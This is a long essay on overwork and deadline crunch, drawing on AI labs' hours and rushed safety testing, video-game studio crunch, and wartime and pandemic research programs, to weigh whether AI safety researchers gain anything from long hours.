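| Meta | Managers moved people onto AI projects with little warning; workers described late nights, weekend work and feeling always on call |
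| Google | A former engineer said AI projects took computing resources from other teams, whose systems then failed more often and kept engineers up at night |

The former OpenAI employee now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI startup, and longer before releases. Someone who works 50 hours a week for 40 weeks and 90 hours a week for eight averages just under 57 hours, which sounds manageable, but those eight weeks may cause most of the harm.

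A few interviews can't show how common these hours are, and people who left because of the workload may be especially willing to talk about it. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to the BBC's requests for comment, and Meta and Google declined to comment.

The researchers interviewed by The Wall Street Journal repeatedly said they worked long hours by choice. Meta's staff had less choice, at least about what they worked on. Workers described being reassigned as being "drafted", and one former employee said that anyone who refused had to quit. Meta has reportedly softened this practice.

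Leaders have also told staff what they expect. In 2025 Google co-founder Sergey Brin called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity, as Fortune reports. The munition workers' output peaked at close to that many hours, but nobody has found the equivalent point for AI researchers. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, told Twitter's staff in 2022 to commit to "long hours at high intensity" or leave, but this is only indirect evidence about hours at xAI.

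### Why competitors lengthen their hours together

Suppose two companies are each building a model that will take 3,000 hours of work per employee. At 50 hours a week, both finish in 60 weeks. One company moves to 60 hours, expecting to finish in 50 weeks and launch ten weeks ahead. The other notices and does the same. Both now finish in 50 weeks, so neither has a lead, but everyone is working ten more hours a week.

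Each company's decision can still be rational. Suppose a company gains 10 points for having a lead, loses 10 for falling behind, and loses 4 for the exhaustion, mistakes and resignations that long hours cause. The table shows one company's result.

| | Competitor keeps ordinary hours | Competitor works long hours |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ordinary hours | 0 | −10 |
| Work long hours | +6 | −4 |

Each company scores higher by working long hours, whatever its competitor does. Both therefore work long hours and score −4, when both could have scored 0.

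The incentive is even stronger if employees bear most of the harm. If staff bear three of the four points, in lost sleep and missed family dinners, the company bears only one and will lengthen its hours for any lead worth more than that.

But the example assumes that longer hours produce a faster launch. If people get no more done in 60 hours than in 50, the longer hours gain no lead, and a company that keeps its ordinary hours saves the 4 points. A company should therefore be slower to copy its competitors' long hours if it doubts that they increase output.

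Investors encourage companies to match their competitors' hours. Harry Stebbings, who runs the venture capital fund 20VC, told European founders that Silicon Valley had "turned up the intensity" and that winning now required working seven days a week. Silicon Valley startups were also copying a Chinese work schedule.

It can also be risky for a company to rest while its competitors keep working. In mid-2025 OpenAI largely shut down for a week so that its staff could recover. WIRED reported that many had been working 80 hours a week. Meta was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers at the time, and one OpenAI leader warned colleagues that Meta would use the break to pressure them into quick decisions. If both companies had closed that week, neither would have had to worry about the other recruiting its staff during the break.

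A legal limit on hours could solve the problem by making every company cut back at the same time. But China's experience shows that a limit isn't enough without enforcement, and one country's limit wouldn't apply to competitors abroad.

In the example, both companies also launch ten weeks earlier. That leaves ten fewer weeks for everyone trying to make the models safe, including people outside the two companies who never agreed to race. A safety researcher who sprints because they think AGI is near may be reacting to a deadline that other people's sprints have brought closer.

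### Safety tests and launch dates

Suppose five safety testers need 400 hours in total to evaluate a model, which is two 40-hour weeks each. If the company moves the launch a week earlier, each tester has to work 80 hours in the remaining week.

The team might finish testing in a week, but some tests take time no matter how hard anyone works. An outside expert may need ten days to reply, and a tester may need to see how a model behaves over a long task before thinking of the right question to ask. If the team does finish in time, managers may conclude that a week is enough and plan the next launch around it.

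The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2024 OpenAI wanted to launch GPT-4o before a Google event and gave safety staff little more than a week to assess it. The staff reportedly worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. According to the newspaper's sources, a later analysis found that the model was more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment rated the model's persuasiveness a medium risk, which was low enough for release under the company's rules.

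Even if that rating was right, the staff had little chance of catching a mistake. People who have been awake for 20 hours are more likely to need a second check, and the staff had no time for one.

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers were getting only days to evaluate new models, down from months. A person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is a good answer for tests that people already know how to run, but it is less reassuring about dangers that someone finds only after two months of trying things out.

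There is a reasonable case for safety staff matching their colleagues' hours. If engineers produce 75% more changes by working 70 hours instead of 40, reviewers working 40 hours will fall behind, and some changes may reach the public without a proper check. The company could instead hire 75% more reviewers, though good ones are hard to find and hiring may take months. It could also delay the launch until the reviews are done, which requires only a decision by someone with the authority to make it.

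The authority to delay a launch is more valuable than another 30 hours of a tester's work each week. A tester who can delay a launch by three days can sleep and look at a strange result in the morning, while one who can't may have to choose between staying up all night and approving something they don't understand. Before joining a safety team, a researcher might ask when it last delayed a launch, and for how long.

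### DeepSeek and the value of a relaxed lab

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek says it has not joined the move toward longer hours. "We generally don't work overtime," its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told staff in a discussion that a Chinese news outlet obtained. Liang said this was because research needs a relaxed environment and DeepSeek does very few things. Employees have no performance targets, and Liang wants assigned work to take up no more than half of their time, leaving the rest for whatever they like (Royle, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't do overtime*).

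If this is accurate, a company worth about $60 billion has competed in AI research without a 996 schedule, which is strong evidence against the view that a lab's staff must work 70-hour weeks for it to keep up.

However, this is the founder's own account. Liang was speaking to employees who would know if it was false, so he is less likely to have made it up, but employees rarely contradict their boss in a meeting. "Overtime" may also mean only work that a manager assigns. That might exclude a researcher who spends the free half of the week on a favorite experiment, then stays until eleven to see the result.

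Liang's second reason is easier for other companies to learn from. OpenAI runs products for hundreds of millions of people, and someone has to respond when they break on a Sunday. An overworked company could try cutting projects before asking everyone to work more. For example, a safety team can run only the three evaluations that would change a launch decision and drop the other ten.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps build the openly available Olmo language models, writes in Interconnects' *Burning out* that overwork forces people into narrower and less creative approaches. As he gets closer to burnout, he says, he writes less well and gets worse at spotting technical dead ends. This is one person's impression, but it matches Salamon's fear that tired people stay on the wrong project.

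Lambert, who rowed on a Cornell University team that won three championships in four years, thinks AI researchers could learn from athletes about rest. He believes that without recovery, mental sharpness can fade faster than physical performance. He also thinks both groups rarely get clear feedback. A rowing team learns how good its training was only when it races, and an AI lab may compare its models with the best competitors only a few times a year. A lab could therefore overwork its staff for months before finding out whether the long hours helped.

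But Lambert doesn't think relaxed work is always enough. Building a competitive model now takes more focused effort than it did two years ago, and he believes people who give it only part of their attention will make models nobody uses. He also thinks Chinese companies' culture may suit the long grind of reproducing what others have already shown to work.

This may explain how he and Liang can both be right. As Salamon argued about sprints, long hours make more sense when people know what will work. Safety teams do some work like that and some that requires new ideas, so a schedule that suits the week before a launch may be bad for choosing next year's research.

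### Do AI tools shorten the week?

AI companies have suggested that their products will let people work less. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI encouraged employers to try four-day weeks without cutting pay. The former OpenAI employee interviewed by the BBC said the company hadn't tried this itself while they worked there.

So far, AI users seem to have longer workdays. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) describes an analysis of 9,140 office workers by ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software. Workdays were up to 90 minutes longer for people who used AI. But ActivTrak measured the time from the start of the workday to its end, so someone who logs off at three to collect their children and logs on again at nine has a long workday without necessarily working more. People with too much to do may also be more likely to use AI.

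Research at the University of California, Berkeley suggests that people who use AI take on more tasks and a wider range of responsibilities, which might lengthen their working day. For example, a programmer who can now produce a passable design might stop waiting for the designer and end up doing some of the designer's job as well as their own.

AI tools also create work. InternetUA's *Навантаження лише зросло* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites a study in which some workers saved up to 11 hours a week with AI but spent about 6.5 of them setting up the tools and correcting mistakes, leaving a net saving of about 4.5 hours.

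Whether employees get time off when AI speeds up their work depends on their employer. TechSpot reports that Meta's chief technology officer has said employees should use the time they save to do more work, and called requests for extra days off "very dumb". Competition also discourages time off. If AI cuts ten hours from a task at two competing companies and one fills those hours with new work, the other will be under pressure to do the same.

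Agents can also make it harder to tell whether a long day was productive. A reader of Lambert's essay described the false sense of progress from managing nine coding agents at once in the hope of finishing ten tasks by lunch. Starting another agent takes a minute, but somebody still has to check its work. A safety researcher who starts nine experiments before dinner may have to stay up late checking the results, or may approve them without reading them properly.

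## Crunch in video games and startups

Video game studios and startups were asking people to give up their evenings to meet launch dates long before the current AI boom. They are the commercial workplaces most like a sprint in AI safety. Many of their staff are young and love the work, the launch date is often hard to move, and people believe the product is worth a sacrifice. Games are easier to judge than safety research, however, because reviews and sales figures arrive within days.

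### Electronic Arts

The best-known account of crunch is *EA: The Human Story* (2004), a blog post published anonymously under the name ea_spouse. The writer's fiancé worked for Electronic Arts (EA), one of the largest game publishers. His team began with a "mild" crunch of eight hours a day, six days a week. Managers said this would prevent a worse crunch later and gave an end date. When that date passed, they raised the hours to twelve a day. Another end date passed, and by the time she wrote, the team was working from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. seven days a week, with an occasional Saturday evening off. By her count, that was 85 hours a week.

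By her account, the project was on schedule throughout, so the usual defense of crunch, that it rescues late projects, didn't apply. She also says that the extra hours had no measurable effect on the game and that the tired team was adding almost as many flaws as it removed. She was angry and wasn't on the team, so her judgment of its output is weak evidence. Her account of the broken end dates is more useful to anyone planning a sprint. Each extension must have looked small to someone already working six days a week. A team could guard against repeated extensions by agreeing that everyone goes back to normal hours on a set date unless the staff vote to continue.

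An employee had already sued EA over unpaid overtime that July, as Crecente reported in *EA_Spouse* (2004). EA denied breaking the law, but a senior vice president conceded in a December memo that the hours had become a burden, and promised fewer late changes to games. *Programmers Win EA Overtime Settlement, EA_Spouse Revealed* (Jenkins, 2006) reports that the company later settled with its artists for $15.6 million and its programmers for $14.9 million. The two settlements together equaled about 1% of the $2.96 billion in annual revenue that Salon (2004) reported.

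The changes to pay and deadlines may have mattered more. EA reclassified about 440 employees so that they could claim overtime, which meant the company had to pay for extra Saturday work that had previously cost it almost nothing. It also moved major deadlines from Mondays to Fridays, so late teams no longer had a weekend to work through just before the deadline. A safety organization could move its deadlines the same way at no cost.

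### Red Dead Redemption 2 and Cyberpunk 2077

In 2010 an anonymous letter from "wives of Rockstar San Diego employees" complained that Rockstar Games had staff working 12-hour days, six days a week, to finish Red Dead Redemption. In October 2018, just before the sequel came out, co-founder Dan Houser mentioned 100-hour weeks. He then said he meant only the writing team, for three weeks.

Dozens of current and former Rockstar employees described their hours to a journalist. Nobody reported 100-hour weeks, but many averaged 55 to 60 hours, and some in New York had worked 60 to 80 for a year or two. Others reported reasonable hours. Rockstar's own figures showed an average of 45.8 hours a week that summer across all its projects, but some staff can work much longer hours than an average suggests. If a quarter of the staff work 65 hours and everyone else works 39.5, the average is about the same.

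Some of the extra work went into the game. In the final year, directors decided to put black bars above and below the film-like scenes, which meant weeks of reframing shots. But people also sat in the office on Saturdays with no work to do, in case one of the founders came by. The game was an enormous success, and one employee who had worked 60 to 70 hours a week for two years said it would never have come out otherwise. That can't be true of the idle Saturdays, though it may be true of the hours people spent building the game.

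The Polish studio CD Projekt Red promised in 2019 to avoid compulsory crunch on Cyberpunk 2077. On September 28, 2020, it ordered six-day weeks until the game's release, according to The Star's *Cyberpunk 2077 publisher orders six day weeks ahead of game debut* (2020). Studio head Adam Badowski said that most of the team understood the decision and that the company paid well for the extra hours, according to PC Gamer's *Cyberpunk 2077 studio is crunching ahead of the game's November release*.

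*Cyberpunk 2077* had sold more than 8 million copies in advance when it came out on December 10, full of bugs. About a week later, Sony withdrew it from the PlayStation Store and offered refunds. Schreier (2020) reports in *Sony pulls Cyberpunk 2077 video game from PlayStation store after user complaints* that staff said the board's deadlines had always been unrealistic and asked the directors why the company had called the game "complete and playable" in January.

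Nobody knows how the game would have turned out without the overtime, but the overtime could not have made up for the schedule. Working one extra day a week for about ten weeks adds about ten working days per person, or two ordinary weeks, even if nobody gets tired. Sony didn't put the game back on sale until June 2021, six months after its release. A team that far behind needs a later release date or a smaller game, and ordering a six-day week can let directors put off admitting that.

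Studios still crunch. According to ScreenHub's *Naughty Dog allegedly ordered mandatory overtime for Intergalactic demo*, Naughty Dog, which Sony owns, reportedly required at least eight extra hours a week from October to December 2025 to finish an internal demo on time, and capped the week at 60 hours. Game World Observer's *Naughty Dog forced employees to crunch to meet the deadline* (2025) reports that the team finished the demo and that most people were due to return to normal hours the following week. Unlike EA's crunch, this one had a cap and seems to have ended. But journalists expected the game only in 2027, so Sony could presumably have waited a few more weeks for an internal demo.

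Rockstar says it changed its methods for Grand Theft Auto VI. Its head of publishing, Jennifer Kolbe, said the leaders had resolved not to finish the game by crunching and gave people paid time off for extra hours, though she admitted it hadn't been perfect (GamesRadar+, *Rockstar vowed GTA 6 wouldn't be finished "by crunching"*). In July 2026, three anonymous union members said some teams never seemed to come out of crunch (The News International, *GTA 6 developers make fresh claims against Rockstar*, 2026). Both accounts could be accurate, since hours vary so much between teams. Rockstar also delayed the game twice and roughly doubled its staff. The delays don't seem to have put customers off, since the publisher estimates first-day sales at $3.79 billion (KBY Technologies, *How Grand Theft Auto VI Was Made*).

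### The Game Outcomes Project

A studio can't make the same game both with and without crunch, so Tozour, Wegbreit and colleagues (2014) surveyed developers about many recent projects. Their Game Outcomes Project asked about 120 questions on teamwork, planning and overtime. They received 771 responses, of which 302 were complete, and analyzed the 273 about games that studios hadn't cancelled or abandoned.

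They measured success by asking about profit, reviews, delays and whether the team had met its own goals. Each answer was worth up to 25 points, for a maximum score of 100.

*The Game Outcomes Project* (2015) compared these scores with how strongly people agreed with five statements about overtime. A correlation of −1 would mean that stronger agreement always went with a worse outcome, and 0 would mean no relationship.

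| Statement, in brief | Correlation with overall score | Correlation with profit |
|---|---|---|
| I worked a lot of overtime | −0.24 | −0.18 |
| I often worked overtime under pressure | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Our team seemed stuck in endless crunch | −0.47 | −0.34 |
| Overtime was due to leaders' bad planning | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| I worked overtime only when I volunteered | +0.36 | +0.28 |

Crunch was associated with many more failures but only slightly fewer big successes. Of the people who reported a lot of overtime, 32% had worked on very unsuccessful games, scoring below 40, compared with 10% of those who reported little. For very successful games, scoring above 80, the figures were 13% and 17%.

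The statement about the amount of overtime was the plainest and had the weakest relationship with success, accounting for only about 6% of the differences in scores. The statement about endless crunch had a much stronger relationship, but it is also a complaint, and a developer who is bitter about a flop may remember its crunch as endless. Late games also lost points for delays, and being late is a common reason to crunch. This may explain some of the correlation with scores, but not the correlation with profit.

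Trouble on a project may also cause both crunch and failure. Suppose 50 well-planned games would each score 70 without crunch, 50 troubled ones would each score 40, and crunch adds five points to any game. If 10 of the well-planned teams and 40 of the troubled ones crunch, the games with crunch average 51 and those without average 64. A survey would then make crunch look harmful even though it raised the score of every game that used it.

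Tozour's team tested this objection by predicting each game's score from the answers to the other questions. Games with more crunch didn't score higher than predicted. The correlations were −0.07 and −0.10, small enough to be due to chance, and the team concluded that crunch can't help a troubled project.

The test doesn't justify that conclusion. People who reported crunch also tended to report high turnover, weeks without feedback and disrespectful managers, with correlations of about 0.5, so predictions based on those answers already included much of any effect of crunch, good or bad. If each team's crunch could have been calculated exactly from the other answers, this method would have found no effect even if crunch had doubled every score. The model also used a great many questions and only 273 responses, so some of its apparent accuracy was luck. For a similar model, the correlation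 between predicted and actual scores fell from 0.82 to 0.51 on responses left out of the fitting.

Games did better when overtime was voluntary. But even among people who chose to work overtime, those who did a little reported better outcomes than those who did a lot. This suggests that choosing to sprint isn't enough to make a sprint succeed, though troubled projects could also explain the result, because they may need more overtime.

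Some teams in the survey made very successful games with little crunch, which is good evidence that it can be done. The survey is much weaker evidence of what a particular team would gain or lose by working longer. The project's members also claim that working 50 hours a week for a few weeks produces less in total than working 40. That doesn't fit the Business Roundtable's findings on building crews, in which those working 50 hours stayed ahead for about 20 weeks.

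### Why studios keep crunching

In a 2015 survey by the International Game Developers Association, 62% of developers said their job involved crunch, 61% said their workplace expected it, and 37% received nothing for their extra hours (Byron, *Crunch*, 2016). Developers who dislike crunch may have been more likely to answer the survey.

The people Byron interviewed mostly blamed fixed release dates and growing lists of features. If the date and budget are fixed and directors keep adding features, staff have to work longer hours. Seppo Helava's teams avoid crunch by releasing small updates often and setting no hard deadlines. Kate Edwards, then head of the association, thought almost all crunch was avoidable if someone was willing to postpone a great idea until the next version.

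A studio with hard deadlines can also plan a modest amount of overtime. *Combatting Crunch from the Margins* describes how Blue Fang Games scheduled one week of about 48 hours before each early or middle milestone and two weeks before each late one. This raised weekly hours by about 20% and ended before much fatigue could build up.

Belief in crunch persists partly because few people have tried working without it. The veteran designer Warren Spector said he had never worked on a game without crunch and had yet to meet anyone who could avoid it without unacceptable compromises. An opinion piece in Game Developer argues that newcomers who hear this from famous designers come to believe that only unambitious studios do without crunch. Confidentiality agreements make it harder for them to find out how other studios manage. A young safety researcher whose senior colleagues all worked 70 hours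 a week could easily draw the same conclusion.

Byron wants studios to measure the effect themselves by tracking the hours they spend on each finished piece of work. His formula subtracts the share of time spent fixing bugs, so a team with more bugs looks more efficient. It would be better to count only work that still holds up a month later.

### The Macintosh and Data General teams

Some celebrated products came from people working very long hours. Apple's Macintosh team and a team at the computer maker Data General both worked like startups inside established companies.

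Most of the Macintosh programmers were in their twenties and had few family obligations. As the launch in January 1984 approached, they worked most evenings and weekends, and the team got sweatshirts that read "90 hours a week and loving it". Shortly before the deadline they asked for two more weeks. Steve Jobs refused, and they finished on time. The Macintosh changed personal computing, but the first version had too little memory, sales slumped within a year, and several leading team members soon left Apple. Burrell Smith, who designed the circuit board, quit in 1985 and covered the 9 on his sweatshirt with an X, so that it read "0 hours a week".

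Tracy Kidder followed the Data General team for *The Soul of a New Machine* (1981). Its leader, Tom West, hired recent graduates and had them "sign up", which meant agreeing to do whatever the project needed, even if they had to neglect family and friends. They got no overtime pay. Data General launched their machine in 1980, but a rival project the company had favored never reached the market. The engineers compared their work to pinball, in which the prize for winning is another game. One of them, worn out by problems measured in billionths of a second, left a note saying he was going to a commune in Vermont and would deal with no unit of time shorter than a season.

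These teams are good evidence that talented young people can sustain long hours for a year or more and finish something extraordinary, but not that the long hours were necessary. Both teams also had unusual freedom and a clear goal, and might have done nearly as well on 55 hours a week. Many people left afterward. A computer company can survive that by hiring more graduates, but it would be harder for a field with few experienced researchers.

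### What the success stories leave out

Suppose 800 startups have founders who work 80 hours a week and 200 have founders who work 45, and that 5% of those 200 succeed.

| Success rate at 80 hours | Successes at 80 hours | Successes at 45 hours | Share of successes with 80-hour founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24 | 10 | 71% |
| 5% | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 10% | 80 | 10 | 89% |

Most of the successful founders would have worked 80 hours a week whether the long hours doubled their chances of success or cut them by two-fifths, so someone who reads only about successful founders can't tell whether long hours helped or hurt.

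A useful study would record founders' hours at the start and then follow every company, including the failures. Good studies of this kind are hard to find. The research on 1,114 chief executives looked at companies that already existed, so it missed those that had failed early. The Game Outcomes Project similarly left out cancelled games, including any whose teams had crunched for years.

Even a complete study would be hard to interpret. A founder may work 80 hours a week because the company is gaining customers quickly, or because it has only two months of money left. Long hours would look helpful in the first case and harmful in the second.

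### How safety research differs

Game developers and computer engineers can usually tell whether they are getting closer to finishing. The Data General engineers ran test programs and saw where the machine failed. A researcher studying whether AI systems hide their goals has no such test, and colleagues may not agree on what would count as an answer. The researcher also has no product release to mark the end of the work, so postponing rest until the work is finished is a poor plan.

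Mistakes in safety research may also stay hidden. Players found Cyberpunk's bugs almost at once, and the studio could fix them. If a tired tester wrongly concludes that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, nobody may notice the error until someone uses the model to build one. Suppose crunch raises the number of mistakes in a project from 10 to 15. If players find 90% of them, the studio is left with 1.5 undiscovered mistakes instead of 1. A safety team that finds only 20% is left with 12 instead of 8.

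Some safety work is much closer to making games. A team building a monitoring tool for a fixed release date has a list of features and tests that the tool either passes or fails. The team could drop features early and plan one or two 48-hour weeks before the deadline.

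## Wartime and emergency research programs

People racing an enemy or an epidemic often can't postpone their deadline the way a game studio can postpone a release, so their situation is closer to the one AI safety researchers with short timelines think they face. Several emergency research programs succeeded, and many of their staff worked very hard, but these programs also had advantages that most overworked teams lack.

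### The Manhattan Project

*Manhattan District History* (Truslow, 1973) describes how the US Army chose Los Alamos, New Mexico, in late 1942 as the place to design and build an atomic bomb. The laboratory started work the next spring and tested a bomb on July 16, 1945, a little over two years later.

The official working week was eight hours a day, six days a week. Research groups usually worked much longer and at irregular times, but there seems to be no record of how much longer. American factory workers averaged about 45 hours a week in 1944, so the official 48 hours weren't unusual for wartime.

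Staff at Los Alamos spent Sundays fishing, hiking and riding, and held parties on Saturday nights. *Then & now* (Spivey, 2022) reports that the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, and the physicists Hans Bethe and Enrico Fermi joined its ski club. But for about a year and a half, staff couldn't travel far or see outside friends except on business or in a personal emergency. The army lifted these restrictions in the fall of 1944, to general relief.

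The laboratory's working population doubled about every nine months, and the whole project involved some 130,000 people, according to Distillations' *Christmas at Hanford* (2008). A group on a 48-hour week would have had to work 96 hours a week to double its working time without hiring anyone.

As Los Alamos grew, its leaders made time for working conditions despite the wartime emergency. In the first eight months, the laboratory's governing board spent perhaps two-thirds of its time on matters like housing, transport and salaries, and once had to decide who should get a single pickup truck. The laboratory also set up a nursery school, which let some mothers of young children take jobs. Anna Salamon has heard people in AI safety say that the emergency in their field leaves managers no time to fix working conditions.

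The project also pursued several technical routes at once, producing uranium for a bomb by three methods and plutonium by a fourth. In 1944 physicists found that the gun-like design they had planned for plutonium wouldn't work, so the laboratory reorganized around implosion, a design that a small group had been studying since 1943. If three routes each have a 40% chance of working in time and their failures are unrelated, there is a 78% chance that at least one works, which is a bigger improvement than anyone could get by working weekends on a single route.

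Scientists hurried at first because they feared that Germany would build a bomb before them. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 after concluding that Germany wasn't going to build one. Almost everyone else stayed, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Richard Feynman later reproached himself for never thinking to reconsider. Some of his colleagues had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan, but Feynman's account is a warning to anyone who starts a sprint for a particular reason without planning to check whether it still holds.

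### Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park was the headquarters of Britain's codebreakers in the Second World War. *Bletchley Park and Big Science* argues that it was more like a large mechanized enterprise than the club of eccentric professors it is often remembered as. Its staff grew from about 130 in 1939 to nearly 10,000 in 1945, according to History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018).

The encyclopedia entry *Bletchley Park* says that staff there worked six days a week, rotating weekly through eight-hour day, evening and night shifts. At the end of the third week, they finished a night shift at 8 a.m. and returned at 4 p.m. for another eight hours. That must have been hard on their sleep, even though they worked only 48 hours a week. The National Archives' *The secret listeners* says that the intense concentration needed to operate the codebreaking machines led to some nervous breakdowns.

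In October 1941, Alan Turing and three other codebreakers bypassed their managers and wrote to Winston Churchill. The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park* reproduces much of the letter. One section was so overworked and short of staff that it had stopped working nights, which delayed the solution of German naval codes by at least 12 hours every day. It needed about 20 untrained clerks. Another group couldn't decode all the messages it received from the Middle East, because its staff were tired and it lacked about 20 typists.

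Churchill ordered his staff to give Bletchley what it wanted "on extreme priority". Within a month, the head of the intelligence service reported that new workers were arriving very quickly.

The codebreakers identified the shortage that was holding everything up and asked for 20 clerks, who were fairly easy to find, rather than asking the exhausted section to try harder. An AI safety team whose best researchers spend their evenings formatting data might likewise look for clerical help, some of which could now come from AI agents.

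### Apollo

In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a person on the moon before the end of the decade, and NASA did it in July 1969. At its peak, the Apollo program employed about 34,000 people at NASA and 375,000 at contractors, according to *10 things you may not know about the Apollo program* (2016).

Of these programs, Apollo has the best evidence of very long hours. Six- and seven-day weeks were typical at Kennedy Space Center until 1969, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. A man who worked on the Saturn V rocket told Air & Space, in *We Built the Saturn V*, that a 15-hour day was no big change for someone who had grown up on a farm. George Skurla, who ran the lunar module work at the launch site, estimated that NASA paid for no more than about 70% of the human effort, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Apollo's Army*. If NASA was paying for 40 hours a week, people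 would have been working about 57.

Much of the strain fell on families. The center's director, Kurt Debus, said Apollo had lost men to family problems, and that wives usually had to be told their husbands would work even harder the next year. A local pediatrician saw many children with ulcers, which had been rare where he practiced before. He also blamed the fear of losing jobs as the program shrank, so long hours may not have been the main cause (Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* quotes both men).

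On January 27, 1967, three astronauts died when a fire broke out in their capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Critics blamed the deadline. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* reports that Senator William Fulbright called it "inflexible, but meaningless". Test teams had been working around the clock since the capsule arrived five months earlier, stopping only for Christmas and New Year's Day.

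The official findings describe a program in a hurry, though they don't list schedule pressure as a cause. In *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, the Apollo 204 Review Board notes that staff received 209 pages of changes to the test procedure at 5:30 the evening before the test. That left them too little time to learn the procedure, but the board decided this hadn't contributed to the accident. The capsule had also left the factory with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished. According to the U.S. Senate's hearing record, *Apollo Accident*, the board's chairman told senators that the program manager had judged it was time to ship the capsule "in order to keep things moving properly".

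The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) put more blame on overconfidence. NASA had used pure oxygen safely for years, and hundreds of highly trained people failed to see that the test was dangerous, even though NASA had commissioned research on fires in pure oxygen. Rested people can become complacent too. Astronaut Frank Borman testified that he had never seen NASA knowingly endanger a crew to meet an operational requirement. The deadline could still have contributed in a subtler way, since people in a hurry may be less likely to look for dangers they don't know about.

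The committee still defended having a target date, because without one the program would take more time and money, but it wanted safety to come first. Two of its members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that landing in the 1970s would be no disaster. NASA redesigned the capsule and didn't launch a crew until October 1968, about 20 months later than planned, but it still met Kennedy's deadline. This example is relevant to a safety team that fears it has no time to pause, though NASA had some luck and could keep working on the rocket in the meantime.

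### How COVID-19 vaccines came so quickly

Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 2. The fastest vaccine developed before then, for mumps, had taken about four years.

Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design within days of seeing the virus's genome, and the first volunteer received the vaccine on March 16. They could move so fast because scientists studying MERS, a related disease, had already learned how to hold a key viral protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize. Others had spent decades making messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the instructions for that protein, usable as a drug. Much of the work behind the 11-month vaccine had therefore been done years earlier, at an ordinary pace.

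Developers then overlapped steps that normally follow one another. Companies usually finish small trials and study the results before paying for a large one, because most candidates fail. Pfizer and BioNTech combined the stages in one plan and began their large trial in July, while still following the first volunteers. The large trial eventually enrolled about 44,000 people, and the vaccine was 95% effective.

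Governments also agreed to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. In July 2020 the US agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of the Pfizer vaccine if regulators allowed its use. The US program, Operation Warp Speed, backed six vaccine candidates and helped pay for factories to produce them during the trials. If testing takes a year and preparing a factory takes another, doing both at once saves a year without longer working days, but the money spent on the factory is wasted if the vaccine fails.

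Some of the wait depended on the epidemic. A vaccine trial can't end until enough people have caught the disease, and researchers can't speed that up by working longer hours. Suppose 20,000 volunteers receive a placebo and the researchers need about 160 cases. If 0.4% of the volunteers fall ill each month, the researchers wait two months. If only 0.1% do, they wait eight months.

Many people worked extremely hard. BioNTech's staff gave up weekends and holidays, and the extra hours probably helped with jobs such as writing trial plans and recruiting volunteers. There is no good estimate of how much time this saved, but it is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the difference between 11 months and four years.

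Haste also caused trouble in the trial of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine. Two ways of measuring a batch gave different results, and some volunteers got about half the intended first dose. The vaccine appeared to be 90% effective in that group and 62% effective in people who got two full doses. The vaccine worked, but the researchers spent months explaining the result.

Teams that failed also worked under pressure. CureVac, another German company using messenger RNA, tested its vaccine in a trial of about 40,000 people, but it was only 48% effective and the company withdrew it. Scientists mostly suspect that the vaccine's chemistry and dose caused the low efficacy. CureVac hadn't modified its RNA the way BioNTech and Moderna had, and working longer hours would not have changed that.

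### One large trial and many small ones

Doctors also needed to know which existing drugs helped people in hospital. Peter Horby and Martin Landray of Oxford University set up the RECOVERY trial, which randomly assigned patients to receive a drug or only the usual care. They enrolled the first patient on March 19, 2020, nine days after drafting the plan. By the end of June they had answers about three drugs.

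| Drug | Result announced | Patients compared | Deaths within 28 days, with the drug | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | June 5 | 4,716 | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| Dexamethasone | June 16 | 6,425 | 22.9% | 25.7% |
| Lopinavir–ritonavir | June 29 | 5,040 | 23% | 22% |

Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, helped the sickest patients most, cutting deaths among those on ventilators from 41% to 29%. Hospitals around the world soon adopted it.

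RECOVERY was fast partly because it required little work from exhausted doctors. They filled in short forms, and the organizers got much of the other information from existing National Health Service records. About 175 hospital organizations could therefore take part during the worst weeks of the epidemic.

Many other researchers rushed into trials that couldn't give useful answers. In July 2020 the news site STAT examined about 1,200 registered trials. One in six was testing hydroxychloroquine or the closely related chloroquine, and 39% were enrolling or planned to enroll fewer than 100 patients. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration (2021) examined nearly 3,000 groups of patients in treatment trials. Only about 5% belonged to trials that were randomized and large enough to give a useful answer.

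Small trials fail because they have too few patients to detect modest benefits. Researchers need about 7,400 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 25.7% to 22.9%. With 100 patients, the chance is around 5%, hardly higher than the chance of a false positive if the drug did nothing. One trial of 7,400 patients would probably settle the question, but if the same patients were split among 74 separate trials, the staff would learn almost nothing even if they worked 80-hour weeks.

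Rushed papers caused other problems. On May 22, 2020, The Lancet published a study, supposedly of 96,000 patients, that linked hydroxychloroquine to more deaths. The World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug. Surgisphere, the company that supplied the data, wouldn't let independent auditors see it, and three of the four authors retracted the paper on June 4. The next day, the RECOVERY trial announced that hydroxychloroquine had shown no benefit in patients hospitalized with COVID-19.

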